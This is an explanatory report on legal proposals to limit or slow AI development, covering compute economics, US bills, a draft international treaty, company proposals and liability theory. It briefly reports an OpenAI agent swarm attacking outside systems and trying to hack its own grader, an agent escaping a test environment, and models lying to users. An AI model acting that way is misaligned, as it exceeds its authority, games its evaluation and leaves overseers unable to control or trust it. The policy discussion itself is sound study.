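# Limiting or slowing the production of AI systems by law: the proposals, their economics and their enforcement

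## How AI systems are produced, and why some people want fewer or slower ones

Limits on AI production are laws, or agreements among governments or companies, that would restrict how many AI systems exist, how fast they improve or how much computing power goes into them. Most existing AI rules govern how a firm builds or uses a system, for example by requiring it to test the system first, label its output or protect personal data, and leave the amount of production to the market. Campaigners began asking for production limits in 2023, and proposals for them have since appeared in bills, draft treaties and company plans. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, made the demand from inside the industry in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

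### From the chip to the answer

The AI industry's main product is the model, a very large set of numbers called weights. A computer adjusts the weights using text and other data until the model can answer questions, write code or do other tasks. This takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs the largest share of these chips, and Google and Amazon design their own, but none of the three runs a factory for advanced chips. Manufacturing is the part of the supply chain where the fewest firms hold the most control. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most advanced chips, and for its most exacting production step it relies on machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells.

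The chips go into data centres, and the firm that owns a data centre is often not the firm that builds models in it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI. They rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google and Meta, by contrast, develop models inside parent companies that own very large numbers of chips. Anthropic now plans data centres of its own, as Forlini reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), but for now a rule on data centres and a rule on developers would often apply to different companies.

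A developer spends most of its research compute budget before the final training run, which produces the finished model. Researchers first test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. They put the share at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. The final run's share of the computation performed is probably higher than its share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often. A limit that counted only the final run would still miss most of what a developer spends on research. It might also do little to restrain a developer that is following the leader, since the follower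 can learn from the leader's experiments and skip many of them.

The final training run has two stages, which Kaplan describes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant by practising tasks and getting a reward signal for good results. Epoch AI found that training times for frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of their day) have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects runs longer than about nine months to be a poor use of money, since a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods.

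Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and half for inference, which served around a billion people. At this stage, parties other than the developer can gain some control over the model. The developer may serve users directly or sell access to a deployer, a firm that builds the model into its own product. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough hardware can run this open-weight model, and nobody can reliably recall the copies.

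### Three things "output" can mean

In the AI industry, "output" can mean the number of models, how fast the best models gain capability, or how much models are used. A rule can reduce one of these without affecting the others, so much of the confusion about limits comes from failing to distinguish them.

If a government required a licence for every new release, fewer models would reach the market, but developers could still train better ones and use them in-house, so the pace of progress might hardly change. A halt to new data centres would first limit how much AI is used. Its effect on the pace would depend on how developers divide their existing compute, since a firm that fears its rivals may protect research and let customers wait. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose the opposite arrangement, which could slow progress considerably with no loss of service.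 In their hypothetical example, a developer cuts research on new capabilities from 66% of its compute to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers.

AI use can also grow faster than the compute behind it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that capacity for running AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. A cap on compute would therefore limit use only loosely.

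### Prices, and costs that fall on outsiders

Most of the economic argument about limits rests on supply, demand and the price elasticity of demand. Demand is how much buyers want at each price, and supply is how much sellers will offer at each price. Price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price changes by one percent. If a 10% price rise makes customers use 5% less AI, the elasticity is −0.5, and a law that raises developers' costs mostly raises customers' bills. The law would cut use sharply if customers responded to that price rise by using 20% less, an elasticity of −2.

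AI customers buy inference, while developers buy training because they expect to sell inference later. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, while its revenue was $4.5 billion. Investors covered the difference. A rule that made customers buy less this year would therefore affect training mainly by changing investors' expectations for later years.

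Economists usually justify restricting a product by the harm it does to people who neither make it nor buy it. Suppose a new model is worth $100 million to its developer and customers together, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $200 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $200 million, so society should expect to lose from the model's release even though the developer gains. Outsiders can also benefit from AI. A cure that AI helps to find is worth far more to patients than the model's owner will ever collect, which by itself would lead the market to produce too little AI. Much of the debate over limits is about whether the harms or the benefits to outsiders are larger, and nobody has measured either well.

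Competition makes the first problem worse. A developer that slows down alone bears all the losses from the delay but shares the safety benefit with everyone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from Anthropic's share prospectus that the company would not slow its progress unless the whole industry did. A month later, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, the work of making a model behave as its makers intend. So a firm will accept some delay on its own. But Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that a firm could not delay much longer alone.

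### The reasons for limits, and against them

The most serious worry is loss of control, meaning AI systems that pursue ends their makers did not choose and that people cannot stop. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the industry closely, wrote that AI able to improve itself without human help would be "likely to cause everyone to die" if it came within about a year. Mowshowitz allowed that the estimates behind that date could be wrong. This worry is a reason to slow the development of new systems rather than to limit how many people use existing ones.

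Amodei fears that criminals or terrorists will misuse AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons, but he also says the danger depends on the safeguards a developer builds in. This supports better safeguards more than fewer models. Misuse is a reason to limit the number of models mainly when they are open-weight, because users can remove their safeguards.

Other reasons concern how much AI is used. Amodei has predicted that AI could replace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Food & Water Watch, an American environmental group, wants a halt to new data centres because of the electricity and water they consume. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's compute alone drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million average American homes.

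Amodei is also a leading opponent of stopping AI development. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. On this view, each year of delay harms people, though nobody can identify them in advance. He also argues that if democracies do not build the technology, authoritarian governments will. For both reasons, he rejects a halt as "infeasible and undesirable", as Lotz reported, and asks only for a slower pace.

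Opponents of regulation also warn that it could concentrate power. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in 2023 that established AI companies stood to gain from rules that would create a cartel of government-approved suppliers, protected from start-ups and open-source rivals. Amodei has faced the same suspicion, and Quartz described one of his earlier essays on AI's dangers as partly "a positioning statement". According to Lawfare's summary, he replies that the law should exempt smaller companies that are not at the frontier. That would protect start-ups but leave open the question of who oversees the officials and the few large firms they license.

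### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 essay

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter. The signatories, among them Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, asked all developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium, or temporary ban, if developers did not stop. No leading developer announced a pause, no government imposed one, and Musk launched his own AI company that July.

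The following year is a good test of the three meanings of output, because for eleven months the number of models grew while the best public score did not rise, although nobody had agreed to stop. Epoch AI rates models on a single scale that combines many tests. It lists more than thirty entries between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, dated February 2024, and none of them scores above GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by less than the margin of error. From April 2024, the best score rose about 90% faster than before.

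Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense at the time, because developers had no good use for the extra months. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, and studying their alignment was, he writes, like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, so he now expects that an extra year or two would greatly reduce risk.

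Two developments changed Amodei's mind about the pace of AI development. First, since about the summer of 2026, AI has been speeding up the building of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet, which is his judgment about where things are heading. He proposes measures ranging from outside evaluators inside each company to limits that developers, and eventually governments, would agree on. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that Musk endorsed the essay and that OpenAI's chief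 executive, Sam Altman, told staff the company was considering slowing down.

The acceleration is better supported than the swarm forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. A small team from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent about eleven weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees for the assessment. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that METR "confidently" ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and found no bottleneck likely to stop the trend. METR tentatively estimates that help from AI explains about 80% of the current acceleration.

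The factor of two is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the tests have clear right answers, and progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic also redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Every version of the estimate is above one, so it seems more certain that progress has sped up than by how much. Faster progress does not mean that harm has already occurred. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low.

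Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much research labour would have to increase for AI capability to grow twice as fast. Capability grows with training compute and with better methods. If each supplied half of the earlier growth and compute keeps its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total rate. If methods supplied two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so two to three times the output needs four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because the easy ideas are found first, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. The result depends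 heavily on the equal weights. If labour had a weight of one third, the four-to-nine range would become eight to twenty-seven.

If Cotra's account is roughly right, a limit on the size of the final training run would not affect the source of the acceleration, but a limit on compute for experiments would affect it directly.

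## The proposals: what each would limit and by what rule

### What frontier AI laws require today

Frontier AI laws in the European Union, California and New York require large developers to study and report on the risks of their models, but don't limit experiments or final training runs. In the EU and California, these duties apply above a compute threshold, an amount of training compute measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer.

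Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and guard the weights against theft. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which is the nearest thing in these laws to a limit on production. But each order applies to one model, and the developer can still train another.

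California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models using more than 10^26 FLOP. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, and those with yearly revenue over $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. Neither law limits the number or size of the models a developer may train. The heads of the big American AI companies have also signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which encourages them to let outside evaluators in (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

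### A ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would impose a permanent ban based on what a system can do and a temporary pause based on how much compute was used to train it.

The ban's scope depends on how it defines superintelligence, and published accounts of the definition differ. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes a narrower test in the bill itself, which requires the system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. Amodei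 writes that AI is already surpassing people "in domain after domain", so a prosecutor could argue that the broader wording covers models now on sale. Both versions also include any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill's ban extends to systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. This less noticed part of the bill might take effect sooner than the ban on superintelligence itself, because current models sometimes lie to their users and a literal reading would already cover some of them. Stan describes the ability to self-modify as a warning sign to watch for, which would be a much milder rule.

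The pause would begin at once and apply to systems trained with 10^25 FLOP or more, the same threshold as in the EU's AI Act. A training run that requires paperwork in Europe would therefore be illegal in the United States during the pause. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The bill would thus let the president largely control the pause's length, by leaving posts empty to extend it or by filling them quickly and writing lenient rules to shorten it.

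After the pause, the bill would set up a licensing system. A company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public release. The more freely the department gave approval, the less this would reduce output. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reported that violations could bring up to 20 years in prison in some cases.

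Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged another objection, that the United States should not bind its own companies before other countries agree to do the same. The bill would have the new department work with the State Department on such agreements, but the American pause would not depend on them.

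The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and it is very unlikely to pass before then. Democrats will control both houses in the next Congress, but a new version would still need the signature of President Trump, who told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

### A halt to building data centres

Six months earlier, Sanders had introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he wrote with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). The bill, now before the U.S. Senate, would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres from the day it became law, including work already under way.

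A site counts as an AI data centre if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. A site also counts, whatever its use, if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cools its hardware with liquid. Twenty megawatts is about 1% of what OpenAI's compute drew at the end of 2025. A smaller site could still count if it ran AI at scale. A liquid-cooled scientific supercomputer that can draw more than 20 megawatts would fall under the moratorium even if nobody ran an AI model on it.

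The bill's effect depends as much on the meaning of "upgrading" as on the megawatt figure. Its definition of a data centre includes equipment such as server racks, so a court might count replacing old chips with new ones as an upgrade, and the bill would then come close to freezing American AI compute. If a court decided otherwise, owners could keep adding compute inside existing buildings for as long as the power supply allowed. Either way, existing centres could keep running, so the bill would slow the growth of AI without reducing what already exists.

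The moratorium has no end date and would last until Congress passed laws that met a list of conditions and expressly lifted it. Those laws would have to require federal safety reviews of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the industry's wealth with the public. They would also have to ensure that future data centres did not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, and that they created union jobs and had the consent of the communities they affected. No statute can guarantee all of that, but a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting every condition, so the list works more as an opening position in a negotiation. The industry would have a strong reason to accept product reviews, for example, if doing so allowed it to build again.

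The Secretary of Energy would enforce the moratorium by issuing subpoenas, demanding written answers, inspecting sites and making future permits depend on compliance. The bill specifies no fine or prison term. A refused permit would matter more to a company that planned to build for decades than to one that believed the next two years would decide the AI race.

The bill also tries to stop companies from building abroad instead. From the day of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to forbid exports of chips and computers for AI data centres, or for training or running AI at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those Congress would still have to write on product review, jobs and data centres. It is hard to think of a country that has all of them, so the clause would amount to an almost complete ban on American exports of AI hardware. The export ban has no expiry clause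 of its own, so it would continue after the moratorium ended.

### A worldwide ceiling on training runs

Apart from that export clause, both bills apply only within the United States. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts an agreement meant to cover every country. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that believes superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. The draft gives concrete form to a late-2025 statement in which tens of thousands of people called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

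The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (the Strict Threshold) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) and 10^24. Smaller runs would need no permission. The ceiling is a tenth of the level at which the Sanders–Casar pause begins, and it is lower than the compute used to train some models that people could already download in 2025. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using existing models, but no developer could repeat either run. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and they think setting the threshold too high would be a far worse mistake than setting it too low. The parties could change both thresholds later.

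To prevent secret training, the draft forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If each chip performs roughly 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about half its rated speed, sixteen perform 8 × 10^15. They would reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks but would need about four years to reach the ceiling of 10^24. Someone with a legal private cluster could therefore evade monitoring on a small run, but could hardly exceed the ceiling without linking many such clusters or waiting for much better methods.

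The main weakness of any fixed ceiling on compute is that better methods let developers get more capability from the same amount. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This rule is much more intrusive than a limit on chips, because a researcher could break it without using any chips. Enforcement would rely on interviews and whistleblowers.

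The United States and China would lead an executive council, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. Members could use export controls, sanctions and visa bans against countries that stayed outside or broke the rules, and could "disrupt" the development of superintelligence if those measures failed. The agreement would last until the world could build superintelligence safely, which the authors think could take decades. They accept that it would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create some opportunities for authoritarian power. They also say the political will for it does not exist. They think that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so they see no smaller agreement that would work.

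### Caps on chip production

None of these proposals sets a production cap, a legal maximum on how many advanced chips anyone may make, although a cap looks like an obvious tool because so few firms can make them. Scher and colleagues would track every new AI chip from the factory and control where it goes, without limiting how many are made. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, lists the supply of compute among the things a government could target. It suggests using the Defense Production Act, which lets the American president direct private industry, but gives no figure for a limit.

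A cap would also take time to have its full effect, because chips already in data centres would keep working. Total AI compute recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, so for every unit of capacity at the start of that year, the industry added 1.6. If a law froze production at that rate and no chips wore out, total capacity would still rise from 2.6 to 4.2 units in the next year, or about 60%, and by nearly 40% in the year after. To stop the growth of compute, governments would have to cut production to the level needed to replace worn-out chips. Even then, developers could move existing chips from serving customers to research.

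### A request for brakes

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the American government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development. The letter asked only for the means to slow down and set no limit or date, whereas the 2023 letter called for an immediate six-month halt.

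The letter's narrower request makes practical sense because governments cannot hold companies or each other to a limit until they can check who is complying, and those checks take time to build. People who disagree about slowing down now can still agree that they want the option. However, a government could grant everything in the letter without ever reducing output.

### Three ways to slow research, and a limit on risk

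A week after the letter, the AI Futures Project published four options for slowing AI through American law. It had drawn them up in less than a week and called them tentative. The simplest is a temporary pause until better rules are ready. Companies would have to use all their compute to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. This would preserve customers' service and companies' revenue, but engineers could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently.

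A more lasting version would require frontier companies to devote at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. OpenAI put about half its compute into research and training in 2025, so the rule would cut a similar company's compute for improving capabilities about tenfold. The AI Futures Project expects some safety research to improve capabilities too, and counts this as equal to another 5% of compute, making the effective cut fivefold.

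A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, since much work is both. The proposal avoids the problem by requiring companies to publish the results of the safety share and, with approved exceptions, the code. A company that used this share to build better models would pay for all of the work and give the benefit to its rivals. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less relevant to the models that matter. The group would therefore start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it only if the arrangement worked.

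Outside auditors with access to company systems would check the shares. They would also have to watch for companies evading the 70% rule by selling computing time to a customer who uses it to generate training data and then sells the data back. Under the proposal, companies would agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data.

A limit set as a share of a company's compute also weakens as the total grows. If the company's compute grows 2.6-fold a year, 5% of it in about two and a half years will equal 50% of it today. The government would have to tighten the shares or set an absolute limit to hold research down for longer. The AI Futures Project suggests adjusting the shares as officials measure how fast models are improving.

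The government could instead leave compute alone and restrict the tools that researchers use. Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could do or assist AI research. The group recommends choosing either this rule or the shares. The rule directly targets recursive self-improvement, since a new model could not help to build its successor until it was well out of date. If AI turns out to speed up research only a little, the rule will barely slow research, which might make it acceptable to people who doubt that the danger is real. Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. An agent designing a training method is easy to classify, but one fixing a bug in software that both researchers and customers use is much harder.

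The AI Futures Project's preferred option, if officials had time to prepare it, is a direct limit on risk. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the law might require the company to stay below, for example, a 1% existential risk per month. This would reward a company for choosing a safer design, which a limit on compute does not. If three companies each ran an independent 1% risk every month for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42%. The group chose the figure to match a total risk of around 40%, which it thinks the United States might achieve alone while staying ahead of China, compared with 75% at full speed. It points out that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Estimates of existential risk are also matters of judgment, so companies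 would press the assessors for low ones and a hostile government could use high ones to punish a firm it disliked. A rule based on shares of compute would be harder to manipulate, but it would limit risk less precisely.

The group's members disagree about whether strict limits should start now, but all would begin trials immediately and impose the limits by the time AI can fully automate software engineering. Their median forecasts place that between 2027 and 2030. They do not specify penalties, but say harsh ones might let the government rely on whistleblowers instead of auditors. If China does not make a matching effort, they expect an American slowdown to be useful for a year or so at most.

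### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic's draft of a federal bill leaked in October 2026, and safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthropic said it would revise the bill. Six weeks later, Amodei published an outline with five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

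*AI*, a newsletter post about the essay (Parekh, 2026), explains how these would work. Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess a model's risks when they begin training it or using it internally, as well as when they release it. A government agency, or testers it licensed, would examine the model and could block its release or stop its training. Evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, much as bank examiners do. Of these measures, only the power to block a release or stop training could directly reduce output.

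Under Amodei's speed limit, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. Its researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime, so the company would lose only the extra help the new model would have given over those two or three months. A company might try to avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count as significant. Anthropic has begun a voluntary version that lasts 14 days and exempts safety and security work. The AI Futures Project's rule has the same design, but its wait is nine months.

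Parekh writes that Amodei had floated two methods of pacing the frontier in September: a cap on compute for capabilities research, and capability thresholds. He now prefers thresholds. An agency would block a model that reached a certain level of capability without matching safety and security, and the developer could proceed once its safeguards caught up. Thresholds give companies a reason to improve safeguards, whereas a compute cap slows a careful company as much as a careless one. But thresholds don't guarantee a slowdown, because models could improve as fast as before if companies satisfied the agency every time. Parekh calls the combination of thresholds and power over training "close to a license to train".

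The value of that licence depends on how strict the agency is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the plan but doubts its premise that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. If Mowshowitz is right, an agency that adopted Anthropic's current standards would approve models it should stop. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He would also let states pass stricter laws and keep companies liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they had obeyed the new rules.

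Some of Anthropic's other voluntary steps go beyond what the outline would require. The company is moving more than 100 staff to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*) and has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the filters that detect misuse. Amodei describes the voluntary measures as experiments, so the company could drop them whenever it chose.

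### OpenAI's evolving limits

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it passed each limit. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do.

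This resembles Amodei's capability thresholds, but Amodei wants Congress to give an agency the power to stop a training run, while Altman and Brockman describe an agreement among companies. They do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. When one of its agents escaped from a closed test environment in September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models, a decision that it says came "at a real competitive cost". That disadvantage is a good reason to want shared limits, but also a reason to expect companies to break an agreement that nobody enforces.

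### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What it limits, and at what level | How long it lasts | Who enforces it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill: ban | Superintelligence, which the bill defines by capability | Permanent | New Department of AI | Up to 20 years in prison in some cases |
| Sanders–Casar bill: pause | Advanced AI trained with 10^25 FLOP or more | Until the department has a full staff and clear rules; licensing follows | New Department of AI | Up to 20 years in prison in some cases |
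| Data Center Moratorium Act | Building and upgrading of AI data centres; exports of AI hardware | Building: until new laws meet the conditions and lift the halt. Exports: no end date | Energy and Commerce departments | No fine or prison term; refusal of future permits |
| Draft international agreement | Training above 10^24 FLOP; approval needed above 10^22; some research | Until superintelligence is safe to build, perhaps decades | Council led by the US and China, with inspectors | Sanctions, visa bans, disruption of projects |
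| Cap on chip production | Number of AI chips made; no level proposed | Open | Open | Open |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nothing yet; asks for tools to slow down | No date | Open | None |
| AI Futures Project: pause | All compute goes to outside customers | Until other rules are ready | Outside auditors or whistleblowers | Open |
| AI Futures Project: compute shares | At least 70% to customers and 25% to published safety research | Adjusted as capability changes | Outside auditors | Open |
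| AI Futures Project: older models only | AI research may use only models at least nine months old | Open | Outside auditors | Open |
| AI Futures Project: risk limit | Existential risk per company, for example 1% a month | Adjusted as evidence changes | Government, using independent assessors | Open |
| Amodei's outline | Use of a new model to improve the next; models whose safeguards lag behind their capability | 60 to 90 days for each wait; a block lasts until safeguards catch up | Government agency or licensed testers | Blocked training or release |
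| OpenAI's limits | Capability relative to people; no first level set | Each limit holds until a company shows adequate safeguards | Nobody named | None named |

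## Economic theory: how liability could reduce demand and output

Most of the proposals above would have an official decide how much AI companies may build. Liability would leave that decision to the companies but require them to compensate people their systems injure, and the prospect of paying might lead them to sell less or release later. The size of this effect depends on the rule that courts apply. Under negligence, the ordinary rule for accidents, a developer pays only if it took less care than the law requires, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

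### Care and the amount of activity

Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) distinguishes how carefully people do something from how much of it they do, which economists call the activity level. Both affect how much harm people cause. Even careful drivers sometimes hit pedestrians. Under negligence, careful drivers owe nothing for these accidents, so they have no reason to count the risk to pedestrians when deciding whether to drive, and they drive too much. Strict liability makes them pay for every such accident, so they drive only when the trip is worth more to them than the harm they expect it to cause. Under strict liability, taxi fares also rise by the expected harm, and passengers take fewer rides.

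The same reasoning applies to AI, and a simple example illustrates the size of the effects. Suppose several developers compete to sell an AI service, and customers buy Q = 100 − P units, where the full price P is what they pay, in dollars, plus any damages they expect to owe for using the service. Each unit costs $40 to produce and does an average of $20 of harm to third parties. A developer can spend $5 per unit on care, which cuts the harm to $10. Competition keeps the price developers charge equal to their costs per unit.

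With no liability, developers take no care, charge $40 and sell 60 units. Under negligence, a court would expect developers to spend $5 a unit on care, because that prevents $10 of harm. A developer that didn't would owe $20 a unit in damages, so developers all take care, owe nothing, charge $45 and sell 55 units. Under strict liability, developers also take care, because $5 of care plus $10 of damages is less than $20 of damages. But the price must also cover damages for the harm that care doesn't prevent, so it rises to $55 and sales fall to 45 units.

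The net value of each outcome is what the service is worth to its buyers minus the costs of production, care and harm. It is $600 with no liability, $962.50 under negligence and $1,012.50 under strict liability. Negligence achieves most of the gain, and strict liability adds only $50 by reducing output further. That $50 is half the square of the $10 of harm remaining after care, so the added gain rises quickly as care becomes less effective. If $20 of harm remained, it would be $200.

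The choice of rule therefore matters most for activities that nobody knows how to make safe. The law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) puts advanced AI in this group in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. American negligence law does little to limit how much of such an activity takes place. Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that an injured person has to identify a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take, and not building the system doesn't count as one.

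Courts already apply strict liability to some "abnormally dangerous" activities, but generally only to uncommon ones. This doctrine fits developers better than their customers, because training a frontier model is uncommon and using one is not. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that courts should drop the requirement that an activity be uncommon. At least in the example, the harm per unit does not depend on how many units the industry sells.

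Shavell's original result assumes that courts judge care correctly and that lawsuits cost nothing. The result also changes when victims can affect the risk. A business that expected an AI developer to pay for every break-in might connect more of its machines to the internet than it should. Shavell proved that no rule based on care and harm can get the activity of both sides right, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss. Strict liability is the better choice when restraining injurers matters more than restraining victims.

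### The routes to lower output

Liability reduces output most simply by raising the price, and the size of the reduction depends on how strongly customers respond to price. If they responded half as strongly, the move from negligence to strict liability would reduce developers' sales by five units instead of ten.

Customers may also buy less because they fear being sued themselves. If users are liable for the damages and believe the harm is twice what it really is, they act as if the full price were $65 and buy 35 units, fewer than under strict liability on developers. Some products would disappear altogether, because nobody in the example will pay more than $100. A use of AI that did more than $55 of harm even with precautions, perhaps in medicine, would have no buyers once the price included that harm.

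Liability can delay a release as well as prevent it. A developer that expects to earn $50 million a month from a new model gains by waiting a month if the extra testing cuts its expected damages by more than $50 million. Weil expects strict liability to cause such delays and thinks they are often desirable.

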